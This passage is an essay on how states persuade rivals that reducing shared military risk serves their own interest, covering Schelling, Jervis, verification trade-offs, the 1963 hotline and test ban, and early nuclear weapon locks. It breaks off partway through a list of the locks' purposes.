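# Persuading rival states that reducing shared military risks serves their own interests, from nuclear arms control to military AI

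## Why a rival might accept restraint, and why it might refuse

President John F. Kennedy, in his *American University Commencement Address* (1963), said that even the most hostile nations would accept and keep "only those treaty obligations, which are in their own interest". He argued that agreements to halt the arms race served Soviet as well as American interests, because both countries would be the first targets in a general war. Governments have since made similar arguments to their rivals about nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and, lately, artificial intelligence (AI). One state asks another to give something up, or to adopt a precaution, on the ground that the other would be better off by its own standards. Such an appeal needs no goodwill on either side, but the rival has to believe what an enemy tells it.

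Arms control means cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. It is broader than disarmament, which means reducing or eliminating weapons. Inadvertent war starts through accident, unauthorised action or misreading rather than deliberate choice, and risk reduction covers the measures that make it less likely, with or without limits on weapons. A confidence-building measure is a usually non-binding step, such as giving advance notice of an exercise or setting up a communication line, that makes each side's conduct easier to interpret. Verification is how each side checks that the other is keeping an agreement. In American usage, strategic stability means that neither side has reason to strike first or enter an arms race. Chinese officials use the phrase more broadly, so two governments can endorse it and mean different things.

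### Common interest without trust

The idea that enemies might cooperate on military matters while remaining enemies took its modern form around 1960, when official policy still treated arms control as a step toward general disarmament. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted in 2005), took nuclear deterrence as given and asked how the two sides could make it safer. He argued that a Soviet gain was not necessarily an American loss, because both countries could lose at once. Both had an interest in reducing the advantage of striking first, since that advantage makes war more likely even when both sides have it equally. Both wanted to avoid false alarms, panic and loss of control, and neither wanted a third country to drag it into a war. They might also save money on forces that cancelled each other out.

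None of this depended on trust. Schelling thought that pretending to trust might even make it harder for each side to work out where its interest lies. He noted that ancient despots who hated one another still exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass.

If the aim is to make war less likely, as in his approach, fewer weapons are not always better. A missile submarine that can survive a surprise attack does not have to fire in a hurry, so each side might reasonably prefer that the other had some. Judging a proposal therefore takes technical analysis, and the analysis goes out of date. Schelling's example was the reconnaissance satellite, which looks like a source of reassuring warning one year and an aid to targeting the next. A rival that hesitates over a proposal may not know yet whether it is a good one.

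Schelling and Morton Halperin developed the argument in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). *Defining Arms Control* (2009), an article on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk, calls their definition of arms control the most widely used. They based arms control on the recognition that potential enemies have some interests in common, and they named three: avoiding a war neither side wants, holding down the costs and risks of arms competition, and limiting the scope and violence of war if it comes. On this view, arms control is part of military strategy. Péczeli (2024) writes in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* that they saw arms control and deterrence as tools for the same national security objectives.

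But a rival also has reason to inspect closely any tool of another state's security policy. *The Purposes of Arms Control (2018)* distinguishes three purposes in negotiations (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds that policymakers have usually pursued several together, as the Nixon administration did in negotiating the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the search for strategic stability cannot by itself explain superpower arms control, which also served to contain challenges to American and Soviet dominance of the international system. Dodge, an American sceptic, argues in the opening pages of *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) that the belief in agreements from which everyone gains has disadvantaged the United States for a century.

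In 1946 the United States proposed, in the Baruch Plan, that an international body take over all dangerous nuclear activities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports one reading of the Soviet refusal, that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. Other causes contributed, including worries about sovereignty and the onset of the Cold War. Hatz draws a suggestive contrast from the same literature with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible only after the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other, when each could see a benefit to itself in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

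### The security dilemma

Two states may arm against each other even if both would prefer to leave things as they are. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the standard explanation. No authority above states can enforce their promises, so each must protect itself, and many of the ways it does so make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its sea lanes open, but the Germans knew that the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever the British intended.

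Statesmen who do not grasp the security dilemma misread how others react to their weapons. Jervis quotes an exchange from the 1949 Senate hearings on the North Atlantic Treaty. When the idea came up that someone might fear the alliance, Secretary of State Dean Acheson answered with the proverb that the guilty flee when no man pursues. On this reasoning, only an aggressor would object to arms that are plainly defensive. Kennedy used the same proverb in 1963 to describe Soviet fears of an American attack, but then warned Americans against a distorted view of the other side.

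Mutual restraint can also fail earlier, because officials never consider it. Jervis found a British army memorandum of 1903 on railway building near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built a line alone, if Russia built alone, and if both built, and concluded in favour of building. It omitted the case in which neither country built, which would have left both where they were and saved them the money.

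### The rival's calculation

An appeal to the rival's interest amounts to a claim about costs and benefits, and it helps to write the claim down. Suppose a state proposes a measure that would make inadvertent war less likely. By its own lights, the rival does well to accept if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > M + D + C + B

The left side is the fall in the rival's expected loss. It multiplies L, the loss the rival would suffer in an inadvertent war, by the drop in the chance of such a war over some period, from p₀ without the measure to p₁ with it. Both chances are the rival's own estimates. The right side adds up what the measure costs:

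- M is the military value the rival gives up.
- D is the cost of disclosure, meaning whatever the measure reveals that the rival would sooner keep hidden.
- C is the expected loss from being cheated, if the rival keeps to the measure and the other side does not.
- B is leverage from danger, the bargaining power a state draws from its opponent's fear that a confrontation could get out of hand.

Schelling pointed out that a state which reveals its forces to be weaker than others had thought loses the chance to bluff or to build a decisive lead unobserved. He thought states had to accept such losses to get arms control. But he also saw that secrecy could hurt the state keeping it. If American planners were about to begin a crash programme based on an inflated estimate of Soviet missiles, the Soviet Union might be better off letting them learn the true number.

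Leverage from danger is the least obvious term. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, since the war would destroy the state that started it. Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a state can instead threaten to do something that might end in disaster, leaving the outcome partly to chance. In a well-known illustration carried by History News Network, two captives stand on a cliff, joined so that if one falls, both do. As soon as one gives in, both go free and the other collects a prize. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can dance towards the edge and win if the other is less willing to risk slipping. A railing along the cliff would make both captives safer, but it would also take away the dancer's only means of winning.

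A state that expects its rival to back down first in a crisis has a reason to leave a danger in place, even one that also threatens itself. Chinese objections to safety rules for encounters at sea rest partly on a similar concern, that the rules would make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China. A state that expects to back down first, by contrast, gains bargaining power when the danger is removed. Jervis points out that the high costs of war give both sides a reason to cooperate but also give each a way to pressure the other, so the case for reducing the danger and the temptation to exploit it are both strongest when war would be most costly.

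An example with invented numbers, in arbitrary units, shows how the terms combine. A rival believes that a measure would cut the risk of inadvertent war from 1% to 0.5%, and that such a war would mean a loss of 10,000. Its expected gain from the measure is 0.005 × 10,000, or 50. If it would lose 20 in military value, 10 from disclosure and 10 in expected loss from being cheated, the total is 40 and it accepts. If it would also lose leverage worth 15 that it draws from the danger, the total rises to 55 and it refuses. Even without that leverage at stake, it would refuse if it thought the risk was only 0.5% to begin with and that the measure would halve it, because the expected gain would then be 25 against losses of 40.

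In the last case the rival disagrees about a probability; it is neither malicious nor confused about its interests. With costs of 40 and a measure that halves the risk, it accepts only if it puts the initial risk above 0.8%, or above 1.1% with the leverage included. Nobody can measure the chance of an accidental nuclear war that precisely, and two honest analysts could easily disagree about whether it exceeds the threshold. Much of the work of persuasion is therefore to raise the rival's estimate of the initial risk, p₀, by convincing it that the danger is real, and the state doing the persuading usually stands to gain from being believed.

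The persuader can also say too much. Jervis notes that a state that stresses how much it would benefit from a deal may lead the other side to think the benefits are lopsided and ask for a larger share. If a state seems to have no choice but to cooperate, the other side has an incentive to threaten to walk away.

The inequality is a way of sorting arguments, and leaders do not actually compute it. It treats a government as a single decision-maker, although disclosure may hurt generals while political leaders may take the blame for a war. It also describes only one decision. Whether restraint lasts depends on what each side expects the other to do next, a question game theory addresses.

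### Two games

Jervis compared relations between armed states to two simple games in which two states each choose whether to arm or hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state most wants to arm while the other holds back. In the stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone, it most wants both to hold back. The payoffs below are again illustrative.

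| Outcome for a given state | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 |
| It arms, the other restrains | 5 | 3 |
| Both arm | 1 | 2 |
| It restrains, the other arms | 0 | 0 |

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, each state does better by arming, whether the other shows restraint (5 against 3) or arms (1 against 0). Both therefore arm and get 1 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 3 each. Repetition changes this if neither side knows which round will be the last. Suppose each state shows restraint as long as the other does, and responds to any violation by arming permanently. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next round relative to the present one. Steady restraint yields 3 in every round, for a total of 3/(1 − w). Cheating yields 5 now and 1 in each later round, for a total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Restraint is at least as good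 when 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, or w ≥ 0.5.

The prospect of punishment holds such an agreement together. A state in this position is tempted to cheat even if it is certain that the other will comply, so reassurance does not strengthen the agreement and may make cheating look safer. Speed of detection also matters. If a state could cheat unnoticed for two rounds and collect 5 in both, the condition becomes w² ≥ 0.5, so the weight on the future must be at least 0.71, or 0.79 for three rounds. A treaty that states are patient enough to keep under good verification can therefore fail under poor verification. Even when the condition holds, restraint is possible but not guaranteed, because two states that each expect the other to arm will both go on arming.

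In the stag hunt, a state that is sure of the other's restraint has no such temptation to arm, because it gets 4 by restraining and only 3 by arming. But it may not be sure. If q is the chance it gives to the other's restraint, then restraining is worth 4q, and arming is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Restraint is the better choice only if q is more than 2/3. A state that is 60% confident in its rival's restraint will therefore arm, even though both states would prefer mutual restraint.

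Here threats of punishment do harm because they give the other side new reasons for doubt. The remedy is reassurance, and Jervis describes several forms of it. Inspection can raise q. So can splitting one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that a betrayal does little damage and each step shows how the other side behaves. A state can also reduce the harm its rival would suffer if betrayed. If the payoff for restraining alone rises from 0 to 1, the required confidence falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Some American analysts argued around 1960 that both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union put its missiles in hardened shelters, because a rival that can survive being wrong about you can wait and see. Jervis notes that a state that protects its rival in this way loses some of its ability to coerce it.

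It is hard to tell in practice which game two states are playing, because they may both arm whether they are tempted to exploit each other or merely afraid. Jervis gives the example of British leaders in the 1930s, who treated Hitler as an insecure defender of limited claims and so offered reassurance to an aggressor. The opposite error, treating a frightened state as an aggressor, leads it to arm more heavily. An appeal to the rival's interest is best suited to the stag hunt, where the rival already wants the shared outcome and lacks only confidence that the other side will cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, the appeal has to come with a way to catch and punish cheating.

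### When inspection exposes too much

Inspection seems to help in both games, yet states have agreed to rather little of it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer an explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Inspectors who can tell whether a state is secretly arming will usually also learn where its forces are, how good they are, and how an enemy might attack them. Monitoring has to reveal enough to assure one side that the other is complying, but not so much that the first side would rather exploit what it has learned. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

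In their formal model, one state may arm and the other monitors it. A deal is possible only if the least monitoring that would deter secret arming is no more than the most the inspected state can safely allow. The minimum needed for deterrence rises when new weapons would arrive quickly or greatly change the balance of power. Suppose deterrence requires a 60% chance of detecting secret arming. A deal is possible if the inspected state can tolerate inspections that give up to a 70% chance, but not if it can tolerate only 50%, however much both states would save by avoiding an arms race. Surprisingly, the model also implies that if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be available, no matter how strong the temptation to cheat.

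The same trade-off links D and C in the inequality. Take the rival that accepted a total loss of 40 for a gain of 50. Thorough inspections might cut its expected loss from being cheated from 10 to 2, but if they raise its loss from disclosure from 10 to 30, the total rises to 52 and the rival refuses. A narrower scheme with a disclosure loss of 12 and an expected cheating loss of 5 lowers the total to 37, and the rival accepts. Designing verification well is largely a matter of finding schemes like the narrower one.

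Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in the open and which spies could count, but not aircraft or armies, which would have required inspectors. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had run down. In the negotiations over intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the United States demanded "anytime anywhere" inspections in 1980–83 without success, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept such inspections themselves. The 1987 treaty used narrower inspections. At one production plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet political leaders had by then concluded that their generals resisted inspectors more to hide waste and incompetence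 than to protect Soviet power. D is therefore an estimate, and the people who supply it may have their own reasons for making it large.

Iraq is the most troubling of the three. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Drawing on captured recordings, Coe and Vaynman attribute this to fear for the regime's safety. The security office that concealed the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. The evidence for Saddam's fears is strong, but it is harder to establish the further claim that full inspections would have satisfied Washington and averted the 2003 war. The survey that settled the question of Iraq's weapons took place after the invasion, when there was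 no regime left to protect, and Saddam had planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended.

In the model, conflict begins only when one side chooses it or rejects an offer, never by accident. The theory therefore explains two of the costs on the right side of the inequality, but not the gain on the left or leverage from danger. It should also apply less to measures that need little inspection, such as a communication line, where a refusal must usually have another cause.

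### Desirability and feasibility

Lamberth and Scharre give a broader list of conditions in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which draws on earlier attempts to restrain weapons to assess which limits on military AI might work. They group the conditions under desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with what they call its horribleness, which includes needless suffering, indiscriminate effects, and the danger that it will destabilise a crisis or upset the political order. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply with it and verify that others do, and how many states have to join.

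Military value matters most. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet states have largely given up chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones, because nuclear weapons are uniquely effective. This reasoning runs some risk of being circular, since a weapon that states have abandoned can easily look dispensable afterwards. The longer study behind the article, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) from the Washington think tank CNAS, partly guards against this by noting that gas is useful because it forces the enemy to fight in masks and protective clothing, which slows troops down and worsens their aim.

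Restraint can fail even when it serves the rival's interest, if the feasibility conditions are not met. At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany both wanted to avoid the bombing of cities, and for a while both held back. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz, ending the restraint. Both sides had preferred mutual restraint, but a crew could break the rule by accident. Simple prohibitions, such as a ban on any use of gas, have lasted better in war than rules that permit a weapon in some places and forbid it in others.

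Lamberth and Scharre find that the legal status of an agreement has had little effect on whether states keep it. States comply because they expect a violation to bring one in return. Péczeli values legal form more because it makes on-site inspections and exchanges of sensitive information easier to arrange and commitments harder to drop, though informal measures are quicker to agree and easier to adapt. The two views are compatible. In wartime, fear of reprisal is the main restraint, with or without a treaty. A peacetime limit on weapons that a state could build in secret requires inspectors with agreed rights of access.

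None of these devices gives a rival a reason to accept restraint. As Daley (2026) writes of proposed limits on AI training in *Proving the Negative*, "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists."

### Measures worth taking alone

Some precautions are worth taking whatever the rival does. A permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed without authorisation, protects a state against thieves and its own officers. Sounder nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and systems through which leaders receive warning and order or withhold nuclear use, is also worthwhile regardless of the rival. A government may also decide by itself to keep a given military decision under human control. This means that people, not an AI system, must make the decision, though governments have not agreed on a fuller definition.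 In such cases C drops out of the inequality, because there is no bargain for the rival to break.

Even on the battlefield, restraint can be purely self-interested. In the First World War, Germany withdrew its sawback bayonet without asking for anything in return, after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing prisoners found with one. James Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare" in a study, cited by Lamberth and Scharre, of violations of the laws of war in 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991. He found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

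Most limits on weapons need reciprocity, since a state that accepts them alone is weaker, but the reciprocity does not have to be written down. When Schelling wrote in 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons for some time without any formal agreement, apparently because each expected that if it resumed, the other would too. He thought a good deal of arms control might happen this way, with one side acting first and showing that it would continue only if the other matched it. Without a written agreement, though, the rival has to work out from behaviour alone what the restraint is for and what would count as returning it.

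A state might sensibly adopt many safety measures on its own, but it gains more if its rival adopts them too. Schelling's example was a nuclear force built to survive an attack and respond slowly. If the rival also has such a force, it has less reason to fear a sudden strike, and so less reason to prepare one itself.

If a measure would benefit the rival alone, there is no bargain to strike, but the persuader can offer information or technical help. Fear of being cheated would not explain a refusal in that case. The rival may consider the danger smaller than the persuader does. It may think that accepting help with the safety of its weapons would show a foreign government how they work. Hatz notes research finding that more complex nuclear safety technologies require more trust to transfer. Or the rival may want its opponents to keep worrying about what could go wrong.

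## Kennedy's 1963 speech, the hotline and the test ban

The United States and the Soviet Union made their first two agreements on nuclear dangers in the summer of 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba to strengthen the Soviet strategic position and protect the island from an American invasion. Kennedy's government discovered them in October and blockaded Cuba. American strategic forces went on alert one step below the level for general war, and Soviet forces went on a lower alert. Burr and Kimball (2022), in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, argue that neither leader wanted war, and that both settled because of the risk that an accident or miscalculation would start one.

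### Slow messages in October 1962

At the height of the crisis, Khrushchev (1962), in *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, compared the two leaders to men pulling on the ends of a rope in which they had tied the knot of war. If they kept pulling, even the man who had tied the knot might be unable to undo it. A messenger brought the letter to the American embassy in Moscow on 26 October, at 9:43 a.m. Washington time. Embassy staff translated it and cabled it to the State Department, which forwarded it to the White House. This took more than eleven hours, according to *TWE Remembers*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

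By the next morning Khrushchev had changed his terms. The historian Serhii Plokhy, interviewed in JFK Library's *Black Saturday*, says that Khrushchev woke to find that no invasion had taken place, decided that the Americans had backed down, and demanded more. His new message came out only hours after Kennedy's advisers had read the old one, so they had two contradictory offers and had to guess Moscow's intentions. When Khrushchev gave way on 28 October, Kennedy replied to the radio broadcast of his message without waiting for the official text.

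After the crisis, neither government had to take the other's word that an inadvertent war was possible.

### What Kennedy offered at American University

In late May 1963 Kennedy decided to give a speech on relations with the Soviet Union. Norman Cousins, an editor and peace activist who had met Khrushchev secretly several times, had urged him to give it and supplied a draft. According to CFR's *John F. Kennedy's "Strategy of Peace" Speech*, Kennedy and his speechwriter, Ted Sorensen, hid the text from the Pentagon and the State Department until the last moment in case officials tried to stop the speech.

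On 10 June, at American University in Washington, Kennedy appealed first to the Soviet interest in survival. He recalled that the Soviet Union had lost at least 20 million people in the Second World War, and compared the devastation to the loss of the United States east of Chicago. He then said that both countries were spending money on weapons instead of on fighting poverty and disease. He argued that a ban on nuclear tests would help the existing nuclear powers deal with the spread of nuclear weapons. He did not mention the possibility of a nuclear-armed West Germany, the case of nuclear spread that worried Moscow most, and he repeated the American commitment to defend West Berlin.

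Kennedy made real concessions about American conduct, but he kept them general and admitted no specific wrong. He told Americans that their own attitude mattered as much as the Soviet one, and he described the arms race as a cycle in which suspicion on each side bred suspicion on the other. He said nuclear powers must avoid confrontations that force an adversary to choose between a humiliating retreat and nuclear war. Most listeners would have connected this to the Cuban missile crisis, though he did not mention it. He also described American weapons as "nonprovocative" and blamed world tension mainly on the Communist drive to impose a system on others.

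Kennedy also declared in the speech that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. An earlier unwritten halt, which Schelling had cited in 1960, lasted from 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. The United States followed with underground tests that month and atmospheric tests the next spring.

The new promise had few military drawbacks for the United States, because it did not cover underground tests and Kennedy could withdraw it as soon as anyone else tested in the open air. The political drawbacks were greater. In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had argued that only tests in every environment could preserve American superiority. An Ohio newspaper, the *Columbus Dispatch*, called the speech an "appeasement cue". A president who accepts such criticism gives a rival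 some evidence that he is sincere.

The Soviet government let its citizens read the speech. Edward R. Murrow, then head of the United States Information Agency, told Kennedy that the government newspaper *Izvestia* had printed it in full, including its attack on communism. His *Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency* (Murrow, 1963) also reported hostility in the French press, where most papers said France would not go along with an attempt to "slam the door of the nuclear club". Rubenstein's *Izvestia Publishes JFK Speech for Soviet Citizenry*, which retells news reports from the time, gives *Izvestia* a circulation of more than 4.5 million and describes Muscovites as guarded but appreciative.

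Khrushchev told the American negotiator Averell Harriman that the speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the speech dates the remark to 26 July, the day after negotiators had initialled the test ban treaty, when Khrushchev had good reason to praise the speech. *Izvestia*'s decision to print the text is better evidence of how Moscow took the speech, because it came within two days, before the treaty was agreed.

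### The hotline

The first result was a direct communications link between the two capitals, which both governments signed on 20 June 1963. The idea dated back to at least 1958. In July 1962 the Soviet Union had proposed better communications between heads of government, but only as part of a plan for general disarmament. The American paper that led to the agreement, submitted to a disarmament conference in Geneva on 12 December 1962, made it possible to adopt the link by itself. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020) reports that the Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963. Kennedy mentioned the proposed link in his speech, but Moscow had agreed to it two months earlier.

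The hotline began as a pair of teletype terminals that sent written messages. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements*, a wire circuit would carry the traffic, with a radio circuit in reserve. Each government would keep the link running on its own territory at all hours and deliver messages promptly to its leader. An annex divided the costs and provided for an exchange of equipment. The link went into service on 30 August.

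The hotline had few of the drawbacks that usually deter rivals from an agreement. Neither side had to give up weapons, change how it deployed its forces or admit inspectors, and a leader revealed only what he chose to send. A leader could lie over the hotline, but he could lie just as easily through an ambassador, so the link added little risk of being deceived.

The hotline also left both leaders able to use danger as leverage, since either could stay silent or send threats over it. Washington and Moscow did not use it in the tense weeks before the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. During the war they exchanged twenty messages, and in one the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, threatened military action and warned of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe". President Lyndon Johnson responded by moving the American Sixth Fleet closer to Syria.

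FAS counts the hotline's use in 1967 as a success, because the United States used it to prevent misunderstandings about its fleet's movements. Miller finds that Johnson also tried to reassure Moscow that he was restraining Israel, but concludes that at one critical moment the hotline made the crisis worse. Both accounts can be true, since the hotline lets leaders both reassure and threaten each other faster. Even a state that relied on frightening its opponents could therefore accept it without losing much. Specialists also warned in 1983 and 1991 that the hotline would probably not survive a large nuclear exchange, when leaders would need it to stop the war.

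### The argument over inspections

The test ban was much harder. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests since 1958, but could not agree on how to handle underground tests. Instruments outside a country could detect an explosion in the air, but seismologists at the time could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The American and British governments therefore wanted the right to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the bargaining over how many inspections to allow each year. By 1963, the number under discussion had fallen to a handful.

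| Date | Western demand, visits a year | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | about 20 | 3, then none |
| End of 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| July 1963 | still required for a full ban | none |

The figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect a fifth of all unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 of them a year. If a government hid five tests among 100 tremors and the inspectors chose at random, 20 visits would give them about two chances in three of reaching at least one test. Seven visits would give them about three chances in ten, and three visits about one in seven. Inspectors would actually have used intelligence to choose, so their odds would have been better.

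The two sides also disputed the number of tremors, and the Soviet side was right. In January 1959 American officials had announced new data indicating that far more earthquakes resembled explosions than scientists had thought. The Air Force had overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. Soviet delegates challenged the figures, but the work was so secret that the error took years to come to light. With only 35 doubtful tremors a year, seven visits would have covered a fifth of them.

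A misunderstanding over the number of inspections made agreement harder. At the end of 1962 Khrushchev agreed to two or three, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had said two to four would be enough. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) replied that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. Kennedy privately authorised his negotiators to settle for five, but the Soviet side would not raise its offer. Even if they had agreed on a number, the two sides would still have had to settle how inspectors would do their work.

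Khrushchev's main objection to inspections was that they would allow espionage. When Harriman assured him on 15 July that the United States had no intention of spying, he compared the promise to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room. *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* reports Khrushchev's reply that the cat would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head. The suspicion had some basis. President Dwight Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get observers into a closed society, and Soviet security had recently caught Oleg Penkovsky, an intelligence officer who was passing military secrets to the West. In his memoirs, Khrushchev also wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". That fear fits Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off.

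Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors, because each side could watch for tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space with its own instruments. Neither side had much chance to cheat unseen. The treaty also required less military sacrifice, since both countries could go on developing weapons through underground tests. At the same meeting on 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections and said he was ready to sign the narrower ban. Negotiators initialled the text ten days later, and the three foreign ministers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

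### Did the speech persuade Moscow?

Several steps toward the hotline and the test ban came before Kennedy's speech, so it cannot have caused them. Moscow had accepted the hotline in April. That month, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had also offered to send senior envoys to Moscow, in a letter reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). Khrushchev had agreed to high-level talks before Kennedy announced them at American University. The West had proposed versions of the narrower ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Moscow had rejected them because they still allowed underground testing.

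Burr and Montford find that Khrushchev rejected a limited ban out of hand until late spring 1963, but by mid-July he was offering to sign one. They credit secret messages between the leaders, and then the speech, with easing tensions. Other events in the same weeks may also have contributed to his change of position.

The most important was the Soviet Union's quarrel with China. While Harriman was negotiating in Moscow, a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping was also there, attacking Soviet policy. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the talks quotes Harriman's cable of 18 July, in which he said he was beginning to form a theory that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to sign so that China would be alone in refusing. His theory fits the timing well, but it was an American's guess after three days of talks, and Washington itself hoped to use the treaty against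 China's nuclear programme. Khrushchev did not respond when Harriman hinted at joint action against that programme.

Public concern about fallout explains the kind of treaty that was signed better than it explains the timing. Alarm had been growing since 1954, when an American test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Khrushchev told Harriman that the ban would reassure people that the air would not be contaminated further, and called that "a big thing indeed". But he had been under the same pressure for years and had still refused a partial ban.

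Khrushchev also told Harriman that the two sides had carried out enough tests and already had an adequate basis for building up their forces. Both had just completed large series, with more than 200 tests between them in 1961 and 1962. The Soviet Union therefore had less to lose militarily than before by stopping atmospheric tests. Khrushchev had other reasons for interest in a test ban, including the hope that it would make it harder for West Germany to acquire nuclear weapons. He had also been moving unevenly towards agreement since the Cuban crisis ended. In December 1962 he wrote to Kennedy that, with Cuba settled, they could solve the "far simpler" question of testing, but in March 1963 he told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection to his offer.

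The speech probably helped Khrushchev act on an interest he already had. In the split with China, he was defending peaceful coexistence with the West against Chinese critics, and Kennedy had just told the American public that the United States and the Soviet Union shared an interest in halting the arms race. This interpretation is based on the sequence of events and on what Khrushchev told foreigners, so Soviet records of his private reasoning could disprove it.

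### Testing after the treaty

The treaty moved nuclear tests underground but did little to slow the competition. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) counts 331 American and 221 Soviet tests before the signing. The United States later carried out roughly 700 more tests and the Soviet Union roughly 500, all underground, so each more than doubled its earlier total. To win the support of the Joint Chiefs, Kennedy had promised to continue underground tests and improve treaty monitoring. The United States also kept ships, laboratories and aircraft ready to resume atmospheric testing until 1993, at a cost of at least $1.6 billion.

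Underground tests sometimes leaked, although the treaty barred states from letting radioactive debris spread beyond their borders. In December 1970 an American test in Nevada sent up a cloud 8,000 feet high, and radioactive particles reached Canada. Soviet tests also leaked. The two governments complained to each other in private but tacitly agreed to keep the incidents quiet, partly to protect the treaty from public criticism.

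Kennedy had also wanted the treaty to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and the evidence that it did is mixed. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks it did, because testing underground costs more. In 1964, however, an American intelligence committee judged that the expense would not deter a new nuclear power, and that a first test had a high probability of success.

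France and China refused to sign the treaty, which both regarded as superpower hypocrisy. China exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964 and carried out 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980. France conducted 50 in the South Pacific before it stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1974. When American officials protested about a Chinese test in 1976, a diplomat from Beijing replied that Washington "had no credentials" to complain because it had done the same.

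## American help with Soviet, Chinese, Pakistani and Russian nuclear safety

On 19 December 1962, a Pentagon lawyer named John McNaughton told an audience in Ann Arbor, Michigan, how the United States kept its forces from firing nuclear weapons without orders. The Soviet Union had the same problem, and Americans would also be safer if it adopted the same safeguards. In later decades the United States considered similar help for China, Pakistan and Russia. Such help succeeded less often than one might expect. It requires no limit on weapons and no promise that the other side could break, so it seems like the easiest way to appeal to a rival's interest.

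### How the early locks worked

By 1962 American nuclear weapons in Europe were deployed with allied units as well as American ones. Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, whether the government could fit them with locks quickly. Wiesner's answer accompanies the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), in which Kennedy ordered locks, the first permissive action links, for every weapon assigned to NATO commands, whichever country's troops were to use it.

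Bombs and longer-range missiles were to get an electro-mechanical lock. According to Sandia, the weapons laboratory that developed it in 1960, crews using the early versions plugged separate coding equipment into the lock on the warhead and entered a four-digit number. The weapon would work only if this matched the number already set in the lock. Otherwise, the crew could load and drop a bomb but not set it off.

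On bombs that could not be fitted with this lock at short notice, a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug, without which the bomb was useless. Crews would keep the plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, in self-destructing safes. Wiesner had no device to offer for the Davy Crockett, a battlefield missile whose small size posed a separate problem.

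A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. Someone able to try one every ten seconds would get through them all in about 28 hours, so a lock of this kind could stop an officer with a few minutes to spare but not a thief with a few days. Wiesner was frank about the limits. He listed four things a lock might be for:

- stopping a single deranged individual
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
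- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle
- making a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it

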